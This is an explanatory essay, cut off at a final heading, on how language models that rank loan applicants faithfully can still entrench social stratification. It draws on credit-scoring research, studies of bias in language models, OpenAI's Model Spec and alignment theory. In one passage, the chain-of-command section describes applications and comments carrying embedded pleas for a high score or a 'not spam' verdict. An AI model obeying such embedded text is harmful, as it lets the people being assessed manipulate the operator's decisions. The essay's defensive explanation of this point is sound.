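# How AI systems that sort people as instructed can entrench social stratification

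## Credit scores, AI models and the people who instruct them

Automated sorting is the use of statistical or AI models to score, rank or classify people so that an institution can decide how to treat them. Banks sort loan applicants by how likely they are to repay, and insurers sort drivers by expected claims. Landlords, employers and governments do similar sorting. For decades, institutions used fairly simple formulas. Increasingly, they use language models for all or part of the work. A language model is a system trained on very large amounts of text that takes instructions in ordinary words and accepts a whole application file as input.

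Such a model can misjudge people or depart from the institution's instructions, but a model that does neither may still entrench social stratification. Suppose a bank asks a model to rank applicants by risk, and it does so accurately. The people at the bottom of the list pay more for credit or go without it, which may be part of what keeps them at the bottom. Whether sorting people accurately and as instructed hardens social ranks in this way is partly an empirical question and partly a question about whose wishes the model ought to serve.

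### How a credit score is made

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) defines a credit score as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as how likely someone is to repay a loan on time. Most scores run from 300 to 850, and higher is better. The CFPB's *What is a credit score?* lists the usual factors: payment history, current debts, the number, type and age of loan accounts, the share of available credit in use, recent applications for credit, and any collections, foreclosures or bankruptcies. People have more than one score, because the number depends on the formula, the source of the records and the day it is calculated.

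Firms that sell credit scores keep their formulas secret, so when the US Congress asked the Federal Reserve to study the effects of scoring, its staff built their own formula in imitation of the industry's. The *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes the steps. The staff took the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people as of 30 June 2003 and drew the same people's records again eighteen months later. They classed people as "bad" if at least one account had run into serious trouble in the meantime, such as a payment 90 days or more overdue. They then searched the 312 characteristics in each person's first record for those that best predicted who would go bad, and kept 19 of them.

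What comes out is an estimate of a probability. Write $Y=1$ if a person goes bad within the 18 months, and $x$ for the contents of that person's record at the start. The formula estimates

$$p(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x),$$

the share of people with records like $x$ who go bad. The score is this probability turned upside down and stretched onto a convenient scale, so that a low risk becomes a high number. It pays to be literal about this. A score of 620 summarises what happened to other people whose files looked similar. The applicant's intentions are not in the file, and neither are next month's layoffs.

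The lender still has to turn the number into a decision, and the simplest way is a cut-off. Suppose the lender gains $g$ on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $l$ on one that goes bad. Lending to someone with risk $p$ pays, on average, when

$$(1-p)\,g > p\,l, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{g}{g+l}.$$

If a lender gains 500 dollars on a good loan and loses 2,000 on a bad one, it breaks even at a 20% risk of default, because four good loans pay for one bad one. It would therefore lend to an applicant at 19% and refuse one at 21%. Real cut-offs can be this blunt. In *Risk, Data, Alignment*, Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) describe an American data science team that selected borrowers with damaged credit by whether their score exceeded 500.

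Alternatively, the lender can charge more. A higher interest rate raises $g$ and moves the line, so some riskier applicants become worth lending to. The higher rate also makes the loan harder to repay, which the formula above ignores. In the Federal Reserve's data, people with lower scores paid higher interest rates. They also seemed to be refused more often, though the staff had to infer refusals from credit enquiries that led to no new loan.

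People decide which borrowers a credit-scoring model counts as bad and which facts it may use. *LendNova* (Shamsi, Novokmet and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system from researchers at the Canadian firm Wealthsimple and the University of Manitoba, counts a borrower as bad if within 18 months the borrower falls 90 days behind or the lender writes the debt off as uncollectible. Lenders sometimes write off a debt because the borrower has died. In Nairobi, where Mwesigwa and colleagues spent nine months studying credit scoring, practitioners worked with several interpretations of risk and negotiated over whether a model performed well enough. US law bars race, national origin and sex from scoring models and restricts the use of age. About 20% of the Federal Reserve's sample had neither of the two commercial credit scores studied, mostly because they had too few active accounts.

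### What a language model does differently

A conventional credit-scoring formula uses a fixed set of inputs, 19 in the Federal Reserve's case, and no other fact affects the score. A language model takes in text, and any word of it can change the result.

Some developers keep the statistical method and change only its inputs. Raw credit records are strings of codes, which credit bureaus condense into a few thousand characteristics and sell at a high price. Shamsi and colleagues instead translate the codes into a plain-English "credit story". A language model converts the story into lists of numbers, and a final stage, trained on past defaults, estimates the borrower's risk of default from those numbers. The output is still a credit score in the sense above, because the developers fitted it to what borrowers did.

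Nubank, a Latin American digital bank with 135 million customers, uses a comparable system daily. Its model, nuFormer, learns from transaction records, and Nubank says this includes the text in them. The bank then adapts the model to tasks such as credit scoring. By May 2026, it had nuFormer in production for credit cards in Brazil and Mexico and for unsecured loans in Brazil (Nubank, 2026). Engineers give nuFormer its task by training it, and nobody types requests to it.

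The other approach is to ask a general-purpose model for a rating. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, prints one such instruction in full. It gives the model the role of credit evaluator at a bank and describes an applicant who wants to borrow 10,000 dollars over three years and has a full-time job, an income of 50,000 dollars, 5,000 dollars in savings, a credit score of 680 and no late payments in five years. The model must then give a rating from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely approve). The instruction does not mention probability, and nobody has fitted the rating to a record of defaults. The ordinary credit score is now one input among several, and how much each counts depends on what the model learned in training. Shamsi and colleagues warn that models prompted in this way often give inconsistent numbers, or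 numbers that do not match real frequencies, though the studies they cite date from 2021 and 2023 and models have improved a great deal since.

Chupilkin had 18 models rate 32 fictional applicants who differed only in sex, race, age, citizenship and education. In the credit task, a degree added 1.54 points on average, being Black rather than White added 0.94, and being a woman added 0.53. These shifts are small against a mean rating of about 77, and no real loan depended on them. Still, one point is enough to change the decision for an applicant right next to a cut-off.

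Models that read free text can also respond to grammar and names. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) includes an application for a $3,064 loan in the name of Li Wei, a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584. A model approved the version in flawless English but rejected one with the same finances and frequent grammatical errors, citing the credit score. That is one application, but *MortarBench* (2026), a test of models that process mortgage paperwork, has a more systematic result. It inserted transfers under different names into bank statements and checked how often seven models classified the money as foreign. The rate was 15.7% for English names and, on average, 58.3 percentage points higher for other names.

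If the lender wanted only a ranking by risk, all of these are malfunctions, and better engineering might remove them. The harder case is a *faithful model*, which does what its operator intends within the rules that the model's maker has set. It would disregard Li Wei's grammar if the lender wanted that, but would count it if grammar did predict default and the lender wanted every predictor in the ranking.

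### Who gives the instructions

A bank that uses a language model in its loan department is the *operator*, the business or public body that deploys the model and instructs it (OpenAI calls this role the "developer"). The *AI company* trains the model and sets the rules that its customers cannot override. A loan officer who types questions into the bank's software is a *user*. The applicant is the *person sorted*, someone whom the model scores, ranks or classifies.

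The person being sorted usually gives the model no instructions. An applicant fills in a form, and the bank's software places it below an instruction the bank wrote beforehand. The model treats the applicant's answers as material to assess, and its score goes back to the bank. The bank has little choice about this, because if the model obeyed sentences in the application, applicants would soon add one asking for a high score. The same applicant would be a user when chatting with the bank's help assistant, but the ranking would still follow the bank's instruction.

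One firm can hold two of these roles, as Nubank does when it trains nuFormer and also lends with it. The person being sorted may not know that the model exists, which is part of the complaint in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a lawsuit that job seekers Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed in California in January 2026. Eightfold sells recruiting software to employers, including Microsoft and PayPal. The plaintiffs allege that it gathers data on applicants from outside sources, processes it with its own language model and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for each applicant's "likelihood of success". If the allegations are correct, Eightfold is the AI company, the employer is the operator and the recruiter is the user. The plaintiffs also say that applicants cannot see or correct Eightfold's report on them, and that employers often discard low scorers before a person has looked at the application.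 Bloomberg Government reports that Eightfold denies the allegations.

Business borrowers are in a similar position. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (October 2026) described banks that let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

### Reflecting a rank and hardening it

*Social stratification* is the lasting division of a society into ranks with unequal resources and opportunities. A weekly lottery makes people unequal, but it creates no lasting ranks if the winners change every week. *Life chances*, a term from the sociologist Max Weber, are a person's prospects of obtaining goods, income and security. Credit scores affect life chances through loans and, as the CFPB notes, through insurance and tenant screening.

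Sorting *entrenches* a rank when it makes that rank harder to leave. Suppose a woman with few savings gets a low credit score. If she would have been just as likely to escape poverty without being scored, the score only reflects her rank. If the score means she has to borrow at a very high interest rate or loses a flat near a better job, and she stays poor for longer as a result, it has entrenched her rank. Sorting entrenches her rank if it lowers her chance of leaving the bottom rank within ten years. The same test applies to a group's chance of rising as a whole.

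$m_0$ is hard to establish because nobody observes it directly and "without the sorting" could mean several things. Before there were scores, loan officers relied on experience and their own impressions of the applicant. The Federal Reserve concluded that scoring had raised the share of applications that lenders approve, so compared with loan officers' judgment, a score may well make some ranks easier to leave. However, the survey data did not clearly show that groups with historically little access to debt gained the most. Nubank's *CTO details AI transformation strategy built on data* (2026) makes a similar claim for the company's own product, nuFormer, crediting it with safe loans to customers whom cruder models would have excluded. By contrast, Fourcade and Healy (2013), in *Classification situations*, argue that markets which classify their customers create new inequalities as well as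 passing on old ones. A wide gap in scores between two groups does not show whether $m_1$ is below, equal to or above $m_0$.

### The lender with 1,400 applicants

In a hypothetical case, a lender asks a model that follows instructions faithfully to rank 1,400 applicants by how likely they are to repay. Half belong to group A and half to group B, but the instruction does not mention the groups. The past default rate is 10% in group A and 30% in group B.

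Part of the difference comes from savings. When the car breaks down, a household with a few thousand dollars saved can pay both the mechanic and that month's instalment. A household with no savings has to choose, and some months it will choose the car, perhaps because losing the car would mean losing a job. More households in B than in A have no savings, though they may be just as careful with money and as willing to repay.

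The figures are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, but real groups do differ in this direction. In survey data from 2004, the Federal Reserve found that Black and Hispanic families had substantially lower income, wealth and financial assets than non-Hispanic white families, along with heavier debt payments and more unemployment. On a scale where 50 marks the median person, the mean credit score in its sample was 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. Its staff could not link the survey to individual credit records, so they could not measure how much of the difference in repayment came from low savings. In the invented case, savings explain part of the gap only by assumption.

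## How a model can follow instructions and still do harm by sorting

The lender asked for a ranking by likelihood of repayment and got one. It takes several more steps to conclude that the ranking hardens anyone's place in society. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. A faithful model produces the ranking that its operator wants.
2. The operator ranks people by their value or cost to itself.
3. On that measure, people's rank tracks the advantages they already have.
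4. Being ranked changes people's later resources and records.
5. Many institutions rank people in much the same way.

Therefore ranks harden, although no model disobeyed an instruction.

The invented lender is designed to fit premises 2 and 3. As before, it gains 500 dollars on a loan that is repaid and loses 2,000 dollars on a default. Group A defaults at a rate of 10%, so the average loan to someone in that group earns $0.9 \times 500 - 0.1 \times 2000 = 250$ dollars. Group B defaults at a rate of 30%, so the average loan loses 250 dollars, since $0.7 \times 500 - 0.3 \times 2000 = -250$. The model scores individuals, so a B applicant with savings may well rank high. But group B will be over-represented near the bottom, even if nobody at the lender dislikes group B.

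Any of the premises can fail. Premise 2 fails for a council that ranks households for hardship grants, because the council puts the poorest first. A model that followed the council's instructions would presumably make social ranks less rigid. If people's value to the operator were unrelated to their existing advantages, sorting might create new ranks, but they would not match the old ones. If being refused a loan had no effect on anyone's later life, the ranking would only describe people. If lenders ranked people very differently, an applicant refused by one might be accepted by another. The argument also assumes that the law and the AI company's rules allow the ranking. These conditions can hold to different degrees, and so can the conclusion.

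Premise 1 comes first because if models do not do what operators want, much of the trouble might be an engineering problem. Later sections test premises 2 to 5.

### What "aligned" means

AI researchers often call a model *aligned* if it does what its operator intends, but they also use the word in other senses. The narrowest is *intent alignment*, which *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A system is intent-aligned if it is trying to behave as the people who deploy it intend. Because this definition concerns aims, a model that aims at the lender's ranking but misreads a payslip is still intent-aligned. It is not faithful in the sense used here, which also requires the model to succeed. The definition of intent alignment mentions the deployer but not the applicant.

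Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, sort the rival definitions by asking what people want to align, and to what. They find three ideals:

- *Task reliability* asks whether a system's measurable behaviour matches its developers' intentions, and counts plain incompetence as misalignment.
- *Takeover avoidance* comes from worries about future systems that escape human control, and asks whether a system is optimising for undesirable effects in the world.
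- *Social judiciousness* counts a system as misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, "create, perpetuate, or exacerbate undesirable societal trends".

The last one changes both the standard and what is judged by it. Applying it to the lender means examining the model together with the loan department and the credit market around it. It is also broader than a test for entrenchment, because a ranking could perpetuate a gap between two groups without making it harder to leave the lower one.

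Jha and colleagues' main claim is that work towards one ideal can set back another. Their example is research that makes models invent fewer facts, which helps against misinformation but also makes the systems more capable, a concern for anyone who fears an AI takeover. Lending produces a similar conflict. A model that predicts default better is more reliable at its task, but it also separates safe applicants from risky ones more sharply, and if premises 3 to 5 hold, that sharper separation causes the harm.

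Jha and colleagues trace social failures either to biased or unrepresentative training data or to "powerful or malicious actors" who use AI for their own ends. A lender with accurate data and no ill will fits neither source well. It is more powerful than its applicants and pursues its own ends, but they call the second category "malicious use", which would be an odd description of a bank deciding on car loans.

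### The chain of command, applied to the lender

OpenAI publishes the rules it wants its models to follow in a document called the Model Spec. It updated the version of 27 October 2025 in December 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), and made a larger revision on 29 October 2026. The older wording is still a good guide to how the rules work. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old and finds the central mechanism, the hierarchy of instructions, fundamentally unchanged.

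OpenAI (2025) calls that hierarchy the *chain of command*. Root rules are at the top, and nobody can override them. Next come system rules, which only OpenAI can set, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines, which context alone is enough to override. Quoted text, attached files and software tool outputs have no authority unless an instruction gives them some.

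In the lender's case, the instruction to rank 1,400 applicants by likelihood of repayment has developer authority, and a loan officer's request to see the results as a table has user authority. The applications have no authority, so the model should not obey a plea for a high score inside one. OpenAI illustrates this rule with a spam filter. A developer asks whether a blog comment is spam, and the comment includes a sentence assuring language models that it is not. The model should still answer that the comment is spam.

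The model then collects every instruction that might apply. It drops any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, are replaced by a later one at the same level, or look like mistakes. So the lender's instruction stands unless a root or system rule excludes it.

The most obvious candidate is "Uphold fairness", a root-level section in the October 2025 text. Under it, the model should consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards to similar cases. When it helps someone make a decision, it must not discriminate by protected traits unless the law or the context requires it, as with age limits. In OpenAI's example, a proof of the Pythagorean theorem that gets 5 out of 5 when the student is named Mike must also get a 5 when the student is named Maria.

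For loans, the section means that two identical files under different names must get the same score. The experiments described earlier suggest that applicants need this protection. But most of the difference between groups A and B is in the files themselves. Some households have savings and others don't, and because savings are relevant to repayment, the model should take them into account under the rule. The rule therefore does little for people whose files differ because of earlier disadvantage. As long as "relevant" means relevant to the lender's question, applying this kind of fairness brings the model closer to the lender's ranking.

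Near the front of the document is a list of red lines, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in the new version. One of them commits OpenAI not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion". Refusing several hundred people a loan is exclusion at scale, if one takes the words literally. The rest of that sentence is about manipulation, human autonomy and participation in civic processes, however, and OpenAI gives no definition there. It probably did not have credit in mind. (If it did, it has banned a good deal of ordinary banking.)

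The October 2025 text forbids the model from quietly helping group B on its own initiative, for instance by moving its applicants up the list. Under the root-level heading "No other objectives", the model may pursue only the goals that its instructions entail and may not take it upon itself to enforce laws or morality. OpenAI adds that a model should keep the company's aim of benefiting humanity in mind when it interprets the rules, but should never act directly on that aim unless someone tells it to. The model should consider the plausible preferences of third parties such as the applicants when an instruction is unclear, but "Rank these people by likelihood of repayment" is fairly clear.

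Under a root rule about side effects, models were also meant to favour the approaches that cause the least disruption to users and non-users. The rule would have fit this case poorly, because OpenAI's examples of side effects are deleted files, emails and unplanned spending, which are by-products of a task, whereas giving a risky applicant a low rank is the task itself. Mowshowitz reports that the new version moves the rule down to user level, where instructions can override it.

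In other ways the revision gives the applicant slightly more consideration. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values as well as specific instructions. It organises the document around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, but another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

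In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new text, OpenAI warns that a model undermines people's agency if it substitutes its own judgment for theirs, whether about one person's true wishes or about the direction society ought to take. The model may point out consequences a person has overlooked and help them reflect, but the person decides. OpenAI says the same approach applies to developers' instructions, which is likely to limit how far the model's care can affect the outcome. The model could tell the lender that much of the ranking depends on savings and that a refusal may leave a household worse off, but it would still provide the list if the lender wanted it.

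OpenAI gives developers so much latitude because it expects those whose rules are too strict for their users to lose business. That makes sense for a shopping assistant, because an annoyed customer can go to another shop. It works less well for people who are being sorted. A lender that turns away good borrowers loses business to its rivals, so competition discourages inaccurate ranking. But competition gives the lender no reason to stop ranking applicants accurately, since it is glad to lose the ones at the bottom. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) expresses the hope that more people will be able to "access, understand, and help shape" AI, but a loan applicant may have a ChatGPT account and still have no say in the lender's copy of the model.

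Together, these rules amount to an instruction to make premise 1 true. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's approach with the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue, so the premise may hold more for some companies' models than for others.

### Four rankings in one list

If the finished list does harden ranks, whose ranking does it harden? At least four are mixed together in it.

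| Ranking | Who made it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's | The lender, by deciding what to rank people by | A different instruction, such as ranking by need |
| The score vendor's | The firm that sold the credit score in each file | Another firm's score, or none |
| The one already in the records | Earlier lenders, employers and landlords, whose decisions left the data | A different past, or different records of it |
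| The model's own leanings | The AI company, mostly without meaning to, through training | Another model, with everything else the same |

The last column describes how an investigator might tell the rankings apart by changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. In practice, the rankings overlap. The credit score in an applicant's file depends on its vendor's definition of a bad borrower, but a lender that offers three-year loans might care about something else. If the lender includes the score anyway and the model weights it heavily, the vendor's ranking partly determines the lender's list.

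The ranking in the records is harder to attribute to anyone. Suppose an earlier lender thought a woman risky and charged her a high rate, which caused her to miss payments. A new lender's model rates her as risky because of the missed payments, and the rating is accurate, since people with such records often default. The model has made no mistake, but it has used a result of the first lender's opinion as evidence about her.

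A model that reproduces a ranking from the operator, the vendor or the records is doing what the lender asked with the materials the lender supplied. It fails to follow the lender's intent only when it applies its own leanings, and even that is debatable when the prompt leaves part of the ranking to the model. The credit prompt in Chupilkin's experiment did this by not saying what the rating should measure. Still, a lender that wants its money back is unlikely to want the model to give applicants extra points for their sex.

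### How faithful are current models?

OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with its Model Spec 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures suggest that compliance improved a lot between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking but remained well short of complete. They cover everything in the document, including personality and tone, so they do not measure how often a model would get a loan ranking wrong. OpenAI has since released several newer models.

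Operators can also get less than they want because of how they train a model. The lender's costs are lopsided, since one bad loan wipes out the gains from four good ones. An engineer might build this into the training by making errors on defaulters count four times as much. Write $q$ for the model's best estimate of an applicant's risk and $w$ for the extra weight on defaults. Under the usual training penalty (logarithmic loss), the model does best by reporting

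$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}.$$

With $w = 4$, the model outputs about 31% for a risk of 10%, 50% for a risk of 20% and about 63% for a risk of 30%. The order of the applicants stays the same, so a cut-off of 50% on the inflated scale selects the same people as a cut-off of 20% on the plain one. In theory, it should not matter which method the engineer uses.

Autor and colleagues found that it did matter whether the weights were applied during training or by adjusting the predictions afterwards. They trained classifiers both ways on two tasks. One was to spot pneumonia in chest X-rays, with cases of pneumonia weighted 99 to 1, and the other used a standard collection of images. In both tasks, the models trained with the weights did worse, even by the weighted measure. For pneumonia, this was true at every stage of training and in every run. Their explanation is that heavy weights inflate all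 the predictions, so there is less to gain from learning to tell cases apart.

None of this involved loans. But if the result carries over to them, an easy remedy is to train the model to predict only whether a borrower will default, and to account for the costs later, when setting the cut-off. The lender in the previous section already does this. Failures of this sort are a reason to doubt premise 1 for a badly built system, and fixing them makes the premise truer.

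That leaves the model's own leanings. Write the score of applicant $i$ as

$$s_i = r_i + b_i + e_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the score on the operator's intended measure, $b_i$ is the effect of any leaning and $e_i$ is random error. A faithful model has $b_i = e_i = 0$. If the errors average out within each group, the gap between the groups' mean scores is

$$\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B = (\bar{r}_A - \bar{r}_B) + (\bar{b}_A - \bar{b}_B).$$

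Experiments such as Chupilkin's, which change only a name or a demographic label, measure the second bracket. In that study, the models rated Black applicants slightly higher than White ones, whereas the Federal Reserve's credit scores are higher for White people. The models' leaning on race therefore partly offset the ranking in the records. The models also rated applicants with degrees higher, which probably reinforced existing ranks, because people with degrees already tend to be better off.

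If the ratings of the lender's 700 applicants from group B were spread evenly over 40 points, there would be 17.5 applicants on each point. A bonus of 0.94 points, the average that Chupilkin found for Black applicants, would then lift about 16 of them over a fixed cut-off. The intended ranking has a larger effect in this example. A lender with perfect foresight and a model with no leanings would refuse the 210 people in group B who were going to default and the 70 in group A, a difference of 140. All these numbers except the 0.94 are invented, and a larger leaning would change the comparison. *MortarBench* did find a large gap between names, though in how bank transfers were labelled, not in whom a lender approved. But in this example, an engineer who removed the leaning would make the model more faithful to its instructions and leave about 16 more people in group B without a loan.

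A model can also have biases that do not show in its scores. *FairStress*, a test released by the research institute Ai2 in October 2026, examines how a model defends and explains its final choice as well as the choice itself. Ai2 found differences between demographic groups even when the final choices appeared fair. This would matter to the lender if a loan officer reads the model's reasons before deciding borderline cases, since a weak defence of an applicant could make the officer more likely to refuse the loan.

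Random error in following instructions, the last term in the formula, by contrast works against entrenchment. An applicant who is unlucky with one lender may be lucky with the next, which weakens the link between existing advantage and rank, as a partial lottery would. This depends on the errors being independent, which they may not be if the lenders all use the same model. Unreliable models also do harm of their own, so this is not a reason to adopt them as a social policy.

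So premise 1 is an idealisation. Current models come fairly close to it in some tasks and fall short in others, sometimes by enough to change who gets a loan. Some of these deviations currently help the people at the bottom, but I don't expect that help to last, because AI companies are trying to remove all such deviations.

### Is harmful sorting misaligned by definition?

Some researchers would reject this framing because they would not call a model aligned if it harms the people it sorts. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, starts from an idea in economics, in which a *principal* delegates a task to an *agent* who may not serve the principal's interests. With AI, this can go wrong because the objective is badly specified, because the principal cannot see what the system is doing, or because several principals want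 different things. LaCroix allows the people a system affects to count as principals, alongside the company that uses it. A system can then perform almost perfectly, be fully transparent and still be misaligned, because it serves one group of principals at the expense of another. The lender's model would be aligned with the lender but not with the applicants it turns away.

One can accept this usage and keep the argument, but its conclusion becomes that a model aligned with its operator's intent can be misaligned with the people it sorts. Premises 2 to 5 still need testing. LaCroix does not think better engineering alone would solve the problem either, and regards alignment as a matter of governance, meaning who sets the objectives and how affected people can contest them.

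The broad usage of "misalignment" is a problem if it leads people to infer misalignment from harm alone. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that the word then becomes a catch-all explanation for failure, which nobody can test independently. Chance can make an aligned system harmful or a misaligned one harmless. It is also unclear how long to wait before judging. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers did severe damage decades later, a test based on outcomes would retrospectively classify the system as misaligned. Großmann would instead fix the target in advance and judge the system against it.

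This does not refute LaCroix, because a target fixed in advance can include effects on the applicants. Before the lender starts using the model, a regulator could require that the ranking not lower either group's chance of leaving the bottom rank within ten years. This could be tested in principle, though slowly. Someone would still have to choose and defend the target, and Großmann objects that people disagree about such choices.

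A model that ranks applicants by likelihood of repayment does what the lender intended, even if the ranking keeps refused applicants poor. The lender could object that it never meant to keep anyone poor, so the model must have departed from its intentions. But Großmann warns that intentions are easy to reconstruct after the fact, and that almost any bad result can later pass as "unintended". We can avoid this by asking what the lender wanted when it wrote the instruction. It wanted a list ordered by likelihood of repayment, and although it did not want refused applicants to suffer, it did not ask the model to prevent that. Had it asked for a ranking that minimized hardship among refused applicants, the same list would have failed to follow its intent, and retraining the model might have fixed the problem. With the instruction as it stands, retraining the model to follow the lender more closely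 would only produce the same list more reliably.

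## The claim that scores create social positions of their own

The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy think scoring creates social positions that did not exist before, and that these positions go on to affect what people can buy and where they can live. The lender's list might instead just record, in order of risk, the places in society that the 1,400 applicants already had because of their parents, schools and jobs.

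This claim bears on premise 3, that rank tracks the advantages people already have, and on whose ranking a model entrenches when it sorts people as instructed. If scores only pass on old ranks, then earlier employers, landlords and lenders created most of those ranks, but if scores also create ranks, the lender using the credit scores and the firm that sold them created some too.

### From class to classification

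Sociologists usually define class by work. Marx asked who owned the means of production, and most later researchers have sorted people by occupation. Max Weber defined class more broadly, placing people in the same class if they share "a specific causal component of their life chances". He held that class situation is "ultimately market situation", meaning the terms on which a person can buy and sell. Fourcade and Healy point out that Weber used credit as an illustration, describing cities where a few rich people controlled lending and interest rates rose with scarcity.

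Weber thought the terms a person could get depended on what they brought to the market, such as property or skills. Fourcade and Healy add that in a modern credit market, a formal procedure converts a person's record into a number, which lenders use to decide what to offer them. Weber knew formal classification well as something state bureaucracies did, but firms now do it for profit. At the time of Fourcade and Healy's 2013 article, FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, claimed that 90% of American lending decisions used its scores.

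Suppose a nurse with medical debts and a recently divorced builder both have a credit score of 620. Their jobs, incomes and families differ, but they get the same interest rate on a car loan. They therefore share a causal component of their life chances, which is Weber's test for a class. Fourcade and Healy call such a position a *classification situation*. Credit-scoring firms leave out race and sex and do not set out to reproduce any group a sociologist would recognise, so these positions are, in Fourcade and Healy's word, "artificially" generated.

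### In or out, and on what terms

A *boundary classification* decides whether someone gets a service at all. In redlining, for example, lenders refused whole neighbourhoods, usually because of the residents' race, until Congress outlawed the practice in housing and credit between 1968 and 1977. Loan officers also made boundary classifications when they accepted or rejected individual applicants. In the 1970s, US government institutions endorsed credit scoring as a neutral replacement that would take race out of the decision.

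A *within-market classification* decides what terms a customer gets. The lender with 1,400 applicants can show how scoring moves people from one to the other. To keep the sums short, give every applicant the average risk of their group. At the standard price, the lender then refuses all 700 members of group B, because the average loan to them loses 250 dollars. Now let it charge group B more, so that each repaid loan earns 1,200 dollars instead of 500. The average loan to group B then earns

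$$0.7 \times 1200 - 0.3 \times 2000 = 240 \text{ dollars},$$

almost as much as the 250 dollars from group A. The lender accepts everybody. The boundary has gone, but the 490 people in group B who repay have paid 343,000 dollars more between them than they would have at group A's price. (This assumes that the higher price causes no extra defaults. If the default rate in group B rose to 37.5%, the profit would vanish.)

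Scoring makes access to credit more equal by letting in people whom lenders used to refuse, but it also divides borrowers by the prices they are charged. Both effects arise together because a lender must measure each risk in order to price it. Whether group B is better off depends on the alternative. A household that needs a car to keep a job may gladly pay the extra 700 dollars. Under the older system, some banks used profits from rich areas to cover their losses on small loans in poor ones, but more often they avoided the poorest places altogether.

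Pricing by risk also changes which customers a lender wants. This matters for premise 2, that operators rank people by their value to the operator. Fourcade and Healy quote advice from *The Banker*, a British trade magazine, to stop chasing accountants, lawyers and civil servants, who repay reliably but earn the bank very little. The magazine recommended pursuing people whom banks used to turn away, since credit scoring could make them profitable. A lender following this advice would still want an accurate model, but its most profitable customers would no longer be the safest ones.

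### American credit from 1989 to 2007

Reformers in the United States had campaigned for wider access to credit since the early twentieth century, partly to drive out loan sharks. Lending terms loosened considerably in 1978, when the Supreme Court ruled in the *Marquette* case that a state could not enforce its cap on interest rates against a national bank based in another state. Banks moved to the states with the weakest caps, and other states weakened theirs to compete.

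Fourcade and Healy's figures for the following decades show both levelling and division. Between 1989 and 2007, the share of US households with a bank account for everyday transactions rose from 85% to 92% overall, and from 56% to 75% in the poorest fifth. Over roughly the same period, more people in almost every social group except the most privileged reported difficulty getting ordinary credit. Many turned to payday loans, which are small advances on wages. The number of payday shops grew from 2,000 in 1996 to 23,600 in 2007, nearly as many as the country's Starbucks and McDonald's branches combined. Payday borrowers must have a bank account, so the spread of accounts among the poor also supplied the lenders with customers.

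These loans typically carried annual interest rates above 400%. At that rate, borrowing 300 dollars for two weeks costs about 46 dollars. Someone who renews the loan every two weeks for six months pays 600 dollars in charges and still owes the original 300. Renewals were common, and the lenders' profits depended on them. The number of shops fell sharply after 2007 as state and federal authorities acted against the industry, though some of the lending moved online and into ordinary banks.

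This is good evidence that inclusion came with division, but weaker evidence that scores caused the division. Fourcade and Healy acknowledge that a bank account is not a loan, and payday lenders do not necessarily look at credit scores. In focus groups from 2010, one borrower defended payday lenders as fair partly because "they're not doing credit checks". Low scores may have sent people to payday lenders by closing off other loans, but the relaxed interest caps could have produced much of the boom without any scores. Fourcade and Healy make a more relevant claim when they say that the gap between the interest rates of high and low scorers had grown enormously since the late 1980s for mortgages, car loans and consumer loans, though they cite a 2007 *Business Week* article for this and give no figures.

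### Three worlds of credit, and the people below them

Fourcade and Healy describe three experiences of credit in the United States. At the bottom, people borrow to get by. A 2009 survey by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, covered people who had bank accounts but still used payday lenders and similar firms. Of these people, 38% did so for basic expenses, and another 19% did so to cover medical bills, child care or lost income. Costly loans are harder to repay, so people who get bad terms because they look risky are likely to keep looking risky.

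In the middle, people borrow to move up, or to avoid slipping down. In 2007, household debt was highest relative to income in the second-richest fifth, at 155% of annual income, and the middle fifth, at 131%. Fourcade and Healy think scores matter most to this middle group, because a better rate seems within reach and people work to get it. At the top, lenders compete for customers, who can use cheap loans to buy property and other assets that rise in value. When the Federal Reserve cut interest rates after the 2008 crisis, in what one bond strategist called "monetary policy for rich people", the benefit went almost entirely to people with high scores, roughly above 700.

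Below all three are people with no score, or with one so low that it only keeps them out. Fourcade and Healy call them the *lumpenscoretariat*, after Marx's term for the poorest outcasts of industrial society. They are mostly poor and often have no dealings with credit reports. In a 2009 survey, 18% of people with incomes below 25,000 dollars had ever obtained a copy of their credit report, compared with 56% of those earning more than 75,000.

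This is a persuasive picture of borrowing, but most of its numbers are broken down by income, so income could explain why rich and poor people experience credit differently. Showing that scores create social positions of their own would require comparing people with the same income but different scores. Fourcade and Healy could not do this on a large scale because the scores were trade secrets.

### Rank as something people earn

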